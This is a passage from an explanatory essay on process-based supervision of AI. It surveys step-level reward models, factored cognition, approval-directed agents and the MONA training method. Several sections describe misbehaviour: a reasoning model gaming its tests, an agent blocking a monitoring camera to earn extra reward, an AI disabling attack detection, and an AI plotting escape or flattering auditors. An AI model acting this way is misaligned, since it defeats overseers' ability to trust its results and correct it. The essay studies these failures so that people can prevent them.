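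Uesato and colleagues also trained automatic judges, called reward models, to score solutions. They trained one on 9,856 human labels of individual steps, and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right. The second judge's scores still agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. The researchers suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the judge than calculating the answer. When they trained the answers-only version on such a judge's scores instead of directly on right answers, its rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, a judge also chose among the finished solutions.

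They warn that their findings in arithmetic may not carry over to other subjects. In arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to encourage sound steps. But an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might do better by manipulating them. Tests on arithmetic are therefore unlikely to reveal the harm that a comprehensibility limit is meant to prevent.

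*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a judge built from GPT-4 learned to predict their labels. Another model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the judge chose one solution per problem, which had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, the judge's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

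Because the judges had learned from different sets of solutions, the researchers also trained smaller judges on identical sets, using the large judge in place of human labellers. The judges trained on step labels again did better than those trained on results.

Safer methods often perform worse, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues concluded that in mathematics process supervision had a negative alignment tax, since it was both safer and more accurate. They did not know how far this result would hold outside mathematics.

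Their result provides little evidence about how much a comprehensibility limit would reduce capability. They trained only the judge and did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. The labellers knew the correct final answers, and about 86% of the solutions they labelled had been graded wrong on the final answer. The researchers also measured success by final answers. One labelling rule did resemble a comprehensibility limit. Labellers were supposed to rate a step positive or neutral only if people could easily verify its calculations, even if the step was correct. But the researchers did not measure the effect of that rule separately.

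### The return to rewarding answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* how it trained an openly available reasoning model. It rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for reaching the correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately left out human examples of reasoning at this stage, arguing that imitating people caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Supporters of a comprehensibility limit want this same restriction, which DeepSeek regarded as a defect.

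DeepSeek also tried rewarding steps and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labelling could not keep up as training expanded. DeepSeek also wrote that using a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the judge takes more computing power. The company did not conclude that the approach could never work. It found that a step judge was good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

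Judging steps also requires people to know more than judging results does. Uesato and colleagues note that developers can train an AI to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but would need detailed expertise in chip design to judge its steps. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, outcome-based training avoids the need for such expertise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that models rewarded only for answers learn to correct themselves mid-solution, and suggests that this would not emerge if rewards controlled every step. It also says that rewarding only answers may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Pachocki's essay explains that OpenAI also rewards its reasoning models for results.

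Step rewards remain in use in 2026, mainly to support training on results. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how they make learning more efficient and help with credit assignment, which means working out which part of a long solution deserves reward or blame. It warns against relying on them as the main reward because models exploit the judge's flaws. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes hybrid rewards, which are based on both the correctness of the answer and the quality of the steps. It warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

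Some researchers are replacing learned judges with fixed checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each part of a program against the kinds of input and output it declares. It also mentions other work that uses formal verification to test whether a step follows by strict logical rules. Such checks are harder to fool than learned judges, but they can approve a valid step that no person could follow, so they do not create a comprehensibility limit.

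*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a checker while the system answers questions about financial reports, not during training. The checker verifies the intermediate arithmetic and where the cited information came from, without access to the correct answers. This is closer to Ought's idea because results play no part, although it covers only the parts of a good answer that a program can check.

### How results get back in

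Human labels are expensive, so developers often calculate step labels from final answers. They have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how many attempts reach the right answer. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five attempts succeed, so the step scores 0.6. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines a soft label as the fraction of attempts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 if none does.

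These labels estimate the chance of success from that point on, not whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a mistake, or take a correct step and then go wrong later. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how well judges could find the first error in a solution, or recognise that there was none. A judge trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5 out of 100, while one trained on 860,000 examples with calculated labels scored 40.1.

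When the same judges had to choose one of eight solutions, the judge with calculated labels did slightly better, choosing a right answer 65.9% of the time, against 64.9% for the one with human labels. Labels calculated from results made the judge much worse at spotting bad reasoning, but no worse at picking right answers.

The greater problem for safety is that a step can score well without anyone understanding it. To score AlphaGo's Move 37 this way, developers would play out the rest of the game many times and count the wins. The move would probably score highly even though it confused the commentators. An AI advising a police force could also score highly for altering crime records if doing so usually led to lower reported crime. The AI receives a reward at every step, but each reward is a forecast of the result, so this is still outcome-based training.

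Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels in their method because an overseer's approval must not depend on an action's observed consequences. They found that when it did, multi-step reward hacking could return, even though training optimized each step only for its own reward.

The problem is likely to grow as developers apply step rewards to agents, which take actions as well as write solutions. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, so developers must estimate this from eventual outcomes. Yet a comprehensibility limit would matter most for agents.

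Uesato and colleagues note that human labels do not keep results out of training if the labellers defer to results, as the police commander might. Developers therefore have to control what the overseer sees as well as who gives the score.

### A plan and a hope

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). Suppose developers ask an AI to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks, prints a proposed step, carries it out, thinks again and prints another. People occasionally examine a printout, rate the proposal, and use the rating to train the AI. Anyone reading the printouts in order sees a sensible engineering process.

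But each printout is also the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. Byrnes therefore felt that calling the arrangement process-based was "almost a shell game", and that doing so confused a plan with a hope. The plan is what the developers do when they train and use the AI. They hope that the printouts show the only process going on. The AI might instead spend its thinking time working out how to escape, and use the next printout to manipulate whoever reads it.

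Uesato and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. They said that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent its reasoning, most of which takes place inside the network.

The damage depends on whether a reader can judge the step from what is on the page. In one of the problems that Lightman and colleagues used, the solution goes from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this, whatever happened inside the model. But if the AI returns twenty relevant trials in the search for studies on iron supplements, a reader can confirm that each is real and well conducted, but can't tell from the list that the AI left out five trials that found harm. The reader might have to repeat the search to find out.

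Process-based supervision still has one benefit despite this objection. If results never affect the reward, training does not reinforce tampering with them, however the AI reaches its proposals. Byrnes agrees that this holds for Holden Karnofsky's version, which allows the AI hours of unseen thinking as long as it cannot act on the world during that time. However, this protection does not show the overseer what the AI is thinking.

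### Making each step small

Ought's post already contained a possible answer to Byrnes's objection, which is to limit how much computation the AI can do where people cannot inspect it, and how much uninterpretable information it can carry forward. Stuhlmüller and Byun think a model is most dangerous when it can conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to a new branch of science that people cannot follow. A small computation with little memory can conceal less. In the iron example, an AI that sees one study at a time and reports only whether it is a randomised trial has little opportunity to pursue a plan of its own.

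Byrnes agrees that this would be safer. If each period of thinking involved only a little hidden processing, he would stop worrying that the AI might suddenly turn against its developers, but he would also doubt that it could do much useful work.

The mathematics experiments suggest that small steps can achieve more than this implies. Lightman and colleagues describe a problem in which the task was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model that wrote the solutions succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, and the judge picked out a successful one. That solution reached −√3 through a series of short steps using standard identities. DeepSeek's figures also support the value of small steps. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) and solved 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. The two models differed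 in other ways, and no overseer approved R1's individual steps. Still, much of what R1 could do seems to have depended on working through problems at length in writing.

An overseer can also miss an error in a very short step. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution gives five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour. There are actually ten, because for each colour Bob can return either of two matching balls. The judge built by Lightman and colleagues accepted the mistake, although the step requires only counting.

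Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Byrnes considers a single pass through GPT-4 more worrying than one through its much weaker predecessor GPT-2, and an hour of thinking with notes and a stored copy of the internet more worrying still. He cannot say where on this scale the danger begins. His comparison suggests that a limit on the number of words per step would restrict models less as they improved, because a stronger model may work out more before it writes each word.

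Developers could partly measure how much reasoning a model can do unseen within a single step by giving it difficult problems and not letting it write out any working. If that ability grew, they would have to make the steps simpler or inspect the computation inside them. A poor score would be less conclusive than a good one, because the test might miss some of the model's abilities.

Developers would also have to set the step size themselves. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that one way of calculating step rewards penalised solutions with more steps. The model eventually learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step, so its work could no longer be judged step by step. A fixed maximum length would prevent this, but the work would then have to be divided into pieces that still made sense at that length. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this division the fundamental problem in building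 a process-based system.

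## Dividing work into pieces a person can check

Research on factored cognition starts from the hypothesis that people or AI systems can solve hard problems by splitting them into small sub-tasks and giving each one to somebody who knows little about the rest. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call a sub-task self-contained if a person can do it without knowing the wider task. For example, someone who solves one piece of a hard physics problem doesn't need to know that the problem is about physics.

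Factored cognition takes division of labour further than usual. The engineers who design a car's brakes know that they are working on a car, and may have spent years learning about cars. Researchers who study factored cognition ask whether a group can achieve as much when nobody spends more than a few minutes on any piece. If it can, limiting each piece to what a person can understand need not restrict what the group can do.

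### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

Suppose a city gives Hugh 15 minutes to decide whether it should build a flood barrier. He cannot work that out alone, but he can ask copies of himself how often the river will flood, what a flood would cost, what the barrier would cost, what else the city could do and who would be worse off if the barrier were built. The copy who receives the question about flood costs can ask other copies separately about houses, shops, roads, hospitals and drinking water. Each copy combines the answers it gets into a reply. A person could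 follow everything each copy does, and together the copies do far more thinking than Hugh could do alone.

In principle, this method can solve any problem that a computer program can, because a computer also works through a long series of trivial operations. The difficulty is finding the right series in short sittings. For example, a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook solves an exercise using concepts and hunches that took weeks to form. Someone who opened the book 15 minutes ago has none of these, so the copies would have to explain to each other things that the reader knows but can't put into words.

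Christiano did not know whether HCH would be as capable as the AI system underlying it. He expected a more guarded human to make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. A reader of his post pointed out that more than one pattern of answers may satisfy the definition of HCH, because the definition refers to itself. If every copy passed its question on and repeated whatever came back, any answer, however strange, would fit the definition. This cannot happen in a finite tree of questions, because the people at the bottom have to answer without passing their questions on.

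Developers would train a model to replace such a tree of sub-questions rather than run the tree for every question. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* examines a procedure for doing this, based on Christiano's work. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to give the answers that this group would give, and repeat the process with the new model. The final model could answer at once what would otherwise take a huge tree, but it would not show any sub-questions. If people then asked it to split the question up, they could not be sure that the pieces were its reasons for the first answer.

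### The flood barrier in 19,531 questions

Suppose everyone in the flood-barrier tree asks five sub-questions, and the tree has six levels below the city's original question. The total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 questions. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. If enough people worked at the same time, including 15,625 on the bottom level, they could finish in under two hours.

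Now suppose that each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, which would be very good for a person working in a hurry. On average, about 20 answers will be wrong. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power of 19,531, or about three in a billion.

The tree may still work if some answers are wrong. If one person overestimates the damage to shops and another underestimates the damage to roads, the errors may roughly cancel. But a wrong answer about whether the barrier would hold could ruin the recommendation, and the person who receives that answer sees only the answer itself, which may look sensible.

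### Trials with people

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Ought, which tested factored cognition with people before language models could do much of the work. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone new. They spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

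Goldhaber and Evans report that 41 players, working one after another, failed to solve one puzzle, probably in part because nobody found a single faulty line of code. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a self-contained job because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

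This was a weak test of the hypothesis. The players had little practice, 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, and everyone could see the whole puzzle. Ought's other experiments used trees, in which participants saw only their own piece. To save time, Ought (2018) let people with full background information answer the sub-questions least informative about whether decomposition works, and left the rest to the other participants.

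In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

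Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. With two layers of argument, the judges accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so they classified 69% correctly. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and under another rule accuracy was 55%. With a single layer, accuracy was 65%, too close to 69% to show that the second layer helped.

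Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, they were "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but only through scattered remarks that no short quotation could capture.

### Trials with language models

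In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary remained. People rated each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so they did not have to read the book. Having them rate summaries against whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

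The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books that it had not seen, and paid two people to read each one. The readers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score they also gave to some human summaries, but on average the model was much worse than people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the separate steps because errors accumulated from one step to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

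Ought later applied factored cognition to its research assistant, Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a crude division of a task into steps. They compared the system's answers with known correct ones, found the step that had failed, and divided or reworded it. One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and what it was. The system classified 71% of trials correctly at first and 98% after the changes. Itduly described 25% of placebos correctly at first and 65% after, though there were only 20 placebos. On two other tasks, accuracy rose from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%.

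The division that looked most like human reasoning did little to improve classification. Reppert and colleagues had the system identify the groups in each trial and ask whether one had received a placebo, as they would have done themselves. Almost all of the improvement came from also having it ask the placebo question about every paragraph and combine the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" classified 94% of the trials correctly, although it described only 10% of the placebos. The developers could understand every step, but they had the right answers throughout and kept whatever raised the score, so the results shaped the process even though nobody trained the model on them.

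In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether dividing a question makes a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reached its answer. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought or wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous text. In a third version, called fully factored, it answered each sub-question separately, without seeing the original question.

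| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed when the reasoning contained planted mistakes | Accuracy lost when the prompt was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

A model that keeps its answer after someone corrupts its reasoning was probably not relying on that reasoning. By this measure, both kinds of division made the model rely more on its reasoning. But only answering the sub-questions separately gave much protection against misleading prompts, such as a user's suggestion of the wrong answer. The model could not adjust a sub-answer to fit a suggestion it had not seen. Answering separately was less accurate than a chain of thought, however. It kept only a third of the chain of thought's improvement over the 79.7%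 that the model scored when it answered straight away after a few examples.

### A million steps without an error

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Better models make fewer mistakes at each step, but even rare mistakes add up over a long task. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it got 15% right with one level and 2% with three.

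*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps errors from accumulating by taking a vote on every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed it without a mistake. For each move, a small OpenAI model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

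If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the winning answer needs a lead of *k* votes over a single wrong alternative, the vote settles on the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

In the flood-barrier tree, *p* is 0.999. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the chance of error on each question from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The chance that all 19,531 answers are right then rises from three in a billion to 98%. Since every question needs at least two answers, the work takes about 9,800 hours instead of 4,900.

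This calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose six people in ten believe that a "hundred-year flood" cannot come twice in a decade. A person picked at random is then right 40% of the time, but a vote that continues until one answer leads by three is right only 23% of the time. Copies of one model may share misconceptions in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

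The researchers supplied the strategy for the puzzle, so it tested whether a system could carry out a plan. Anyone who understands that strategy understands the whole solution without reading a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues call the ability to create ideas and plans "insight" and leave it mostly to future work. In early experiments with multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to divide the problem and vote on the proposals, and they describe the results as promising.

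Other recent work also has models divide the work. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that divisions designed by people suit established procedures, such as the stages of software development, but adapt poorly to individual cases. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), a model splits a problem, marks which pieces depend on others and solves each piece with as little information as possible about the larger tasks it belongs to. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check a claim by listing its parts and asking about each. As in Ought's experiment, the whole claim fails if one part proves false.

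These methods leave a record that people can read, but they may not divide the work in ways that people find sensible. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a small model to split claims for an automatic fact-checker, and reaches 71% accuracy when true and false claims count equally. It compares this approach with an earlier method that rewards a model according to the checker's confidence, so a model trained that way could learn to divide claims in ways that raise that confidence. Under a comprehensibility limit, a person would have to approve the division as well as the pieces.

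### When nobody understands the whole

Suppose all 19,531 of the city's questions have answers, and everyone involved understands their own piece. The mayor reads a recommendation to build the barrier and five reasons for it. Has the city kept to a comprehensibility limit?

There is a good case that a person can still check the whole answer when the work is divided. Combining answers is also a piece of the work, so at every point somebody judged that five answers supported a reply. The mayor can see why the barrier is worth building if the five reasons are true. She can also ask what supports any of them, and reach the bottom of the tree in six steps. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since a reader who doubts a fact in a summary can often trace it back to the book. Large organisations seldom offer anything better, since no engineer understands every part of an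 airliner, for example.

A reader of the relay post compared the arrangement to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an outsider can see what is happening by following the official flow of information. The reader warned that training does not produce this by default, because people in real bureaucracies learn to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear.

The argument against this is that the mayor has taken the five reasons on trust. The mayor can easily trace a doubt to its source, but first has to know what to doubt, and some of what matters may not appear in any piece. One film review in Ought's experiment described the humiliations a decent woman suffers in the film, including a stranger spoiling the plot of the book she is reading. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable. Wu and colleagues give the example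 of a novel in which love or resentment builds up through details each too small for a chapter summary. Every chapter summary could be correct, and the final summary would still miss the main theme.

A plan can also be harmful only because of how its parts combine. Suppose one branch of the city's tree saves money by closing an old pumping station, because the new barrier will keep the river out. Another branch chooses a cheaper barrier that leaks slightly, because the pumping station can remove the water. Each decision is easy to understand and sensible on its own, but together they let the city flood. The two branches may meet only several levels higher up, where the answers include "maintenance savings" and "barrier cost" but no mention of pumps.

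Checking every combination is not feasible. The bottom level alone contains about 122 million pairs of questions, which would take about 30 million hours to check at 15 minutes a pair. The city could instead have the people working on each branch list their assumptions about the other branches, and somebody who read the lists would probably notice the pumping station. This would catch conflicts between assumptions that people thought to write down.

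The way a task is divided may also be at fault. Saunders considers an AI that has to work out what action its user wants. It might split this into two questions, first what the user's values are and then which action is best according to those values. Both questions sound reasonable, but the AI would then pursue an approximate description of the user's values as if it were exact, and might do something the user would hate.

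Letting each person see more of the problem could remedy this, but longer messages also leave more room for misleading arguments, and a person persuaded by one may pass it up the tree to others. Saunders describes a stricter design by Christiano that limits what each person can read to protect them from such arguments. Christiano guessed that it would probably be safe if each person could receive only about 100 million different messages, which is enough for any two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A person who sees so little could not use most of what they know, because much human skill depends on seeing the whole task. A translator, for example, would translate a sentence less well if they saw only a few words at a time.

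Whether the city has kept to the limit therefore depends on why it wanted one. If the purpose was to avoid training AI on results, understanding the pieces is enough, as long as people approved them without knowing the results. If the purpose was to catch mistakes, the tree helps people find an error inside one piece but is much less useful for a problem like the pumping station. If the purpose was to keep voters in control, they could do so without reading any of the 19,531 answers, as long as they knew whom the barrier would protect, who would pay for it and whose homes would make way for it.

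## Training only on plans an overseer approves in advance

Splitting up a task makes each piece easier to judge, but developers still have to train on those judgments without letting the results of the AI's actions influence training. In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which are AI systems built around the overseer's opinion of each action, formed before the action has any effect.

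### An agent guided by its overseer's opinion

Christiano's example has a human overseer, again called Hugh, and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rates some actions to give Arthur examples to learn from, but Arthur doesn't have to wait for him every time. If Arthur plays chess, it plays the move Hugh would rate highest, even when there is a stronger one. An action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur's performance is limited by the less able of the two.

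In return, Christiano expected design mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh only glanced at each proposal, Arthur would learn to do careless work. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had also approved actions that hid the problem. By contrast, an AI pursuing a goal that its designers had got slightly wrong would have a reason to hide the error from them, because they would correct it.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead rates a needless detour 0.9 and driving onto a collapsing bridge −100, the expected rating falls to −0.01 for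 the bridge and rises to about 0.9 for the detour, so Arthur takes the detour.

### Rejecting whatever the overseer cannot follow

In the comments on one of Christiano's later essays, a reader asked why an overseer shouldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they cannot see. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but the reader thought this was acceptable because developers could strengthen the overseer later, for instance with AI assistance.

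Christiano replied that such an AI would fall behind systems trained in other ways. He thought that much intelligent human behaviour might work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects every action of this kind prevents the AI from ever using them. Strengthening the overseer might not help until the AI was much more capable too, and by then the AI could have found useful actions that were even harder to explain.

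He described the same choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

The reader suggested a compromise in which the overseer approves such an action after seeing it work before. Christiano answered that this would bring back the original danger, because the AI may know that an action only looked good. He gave the example of an AI that defends a computer network and earns reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI could earn the reward, and build up an excellent record, by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

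The reader then suggested that the overseer ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano objected that people who work out a sophisticated plan understand why it works, while someone assessing another person's plan may not. He also doubted that overseers could sort actions into those they understand and those they don't, because every action has some consequences they understand and many they don't.

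This last point applies to any comprehensibility limit. An engineer who approves a new valve may understand why it will lower the pressure in a pipe without knowing how the metal will age. Overseers can be asked to understand, at most, how an action is supposed to help, so it may still have side effects that nobody has considered. Even that standard is hard to apply without looking at results. Christiano accepted that overseers sometimes expect an action to work because similar actions have worked, and that they would lose a great deal by giving up this kind of reasoning.

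The main disagreement was over how much capability is lost when overseers reject an AI's plans. The reader expected this loss to shrink as overseers improved, while Christiano thought the AI's unexplained discoveries might remain beyond their understanding.

### Thinking in isolation, then proposing

The version of process-based supervision put forward by Holden Karnofsky applies approval in foresight to an AI that may think for hours in ways nobody can read. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes reconstructs it after a long exchange with Karnofsky:

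1. The AI thinks for a limited time, cut off from people and from the live internet.
2. It proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, developers pause the system, and an auditor judges how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgment to adjust only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous proposal.
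5. When there is no audit, a person or a simple program carries out the step, and the AI starts thinking again.

The restriction on training matters as much as the isolation. Suppose the AI is designing a cheaper lidar, and last week it sent an email that tricked a supplier into sharing confidential designs. This week it uses those designs in a proposal that impresses the auditor. If training also credited last week's email for this week's rating, it would reinforce the trick even though the auditor never approved it.

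Byrnes thinks the arrangement solves one problem. An AI trained on results might make small, unnoticed grabs for money, influence or computing power, do better at its task because of them, and so learn to make bigger ones. He does not think the arrangement prevents an AI that has always behaved well from suddenly turning against its developers, and he still expects the AI to learn to make proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky argues that a habit of flattering auditors is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing power, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

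Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes, whenever they finish an email, that the world will end before it is sent and that their boss will then judge them on the email alone. When the world carries on, they begin the next email with the same belief. Real employees, even lazy or dishonest ones, care at least a little about the reply they get, but this one cares only about the reply the boss expects.

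### Removing future rewards from the calculation

Farquhar and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The training is myopic because it reinforces each step only for that step's immediate reward. The overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each step will be later.

The method targets what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI gets undeserved reward by combining two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. An employee does something similar by first persuading the auditor to skip a branch office and then stealing from that branch. Single-step reward hacking needs only one bad action that scores well, such as a flattering answer.

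In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *t* that gives the highest value of

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[*γ* *r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …].

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the AI takes in it, and *r* is the reward for taking that action in that situation. E stands for the average over the ways things might turn out. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, and the sum runs to the end of the task. MONA replaces all this with

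*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Nothing that happens after step *t* appears in the formula.

One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. An agent on a small grid can push two boxes, and the researchers want it to push one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move that doesn't put one there. If the agent blocks the camera with one box before pushing the other into the hole, the game continues and the agent can score twice.

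Suppose the honest route takes five moves and the hack takes twenty. If later rewards count in full, the honest route is worth 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 points and the hack is worth 2 − 0.18 = 1.82, so ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 points for moving a box towards the camera, and the two points this makes possible later don't count towards the reward for that move. An overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of the move either. The agent might be able to work out that blocking the camera would earn more points, but training gives it no reason to act on this.

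Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts in evaluating the action. In ordinary training, an action can affect every later situation in the task, and the rewards at every stage count, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later situations and rewards. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two things and the present situation. It may still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

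Training on one step at a time does not by itself stop the AI from outperforming its overseer. Suppose an expert accurately scores each action by how well the expert would do if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will do at least as well on average as the expert. It can do better because the expert might not have chosen the highest-scoring action. If the scores instead reflected the best possible play after each action, the agent would play perfectly. The overseer's foresight therefore limits the agent, which is why the researchers doubt that MONA could produce a Move 37.

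### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks they designed to allow multi-step reward hacking. In each comparison, both agents received the same scores at the same steps. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited each step with rewards earned later.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems by first writing ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then writing the program. A separate copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem well. The program's score depended mainly on how many of these tests it passed.

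One problem is to determine whether a triangle with given side lengths is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then pass them all with a program that always answers "true". A penalty for long programs also took between 0.2 and 1 point off a typical answer, while passing every test earned only 1 point, so tests that a very short program could pass were especially valuable.

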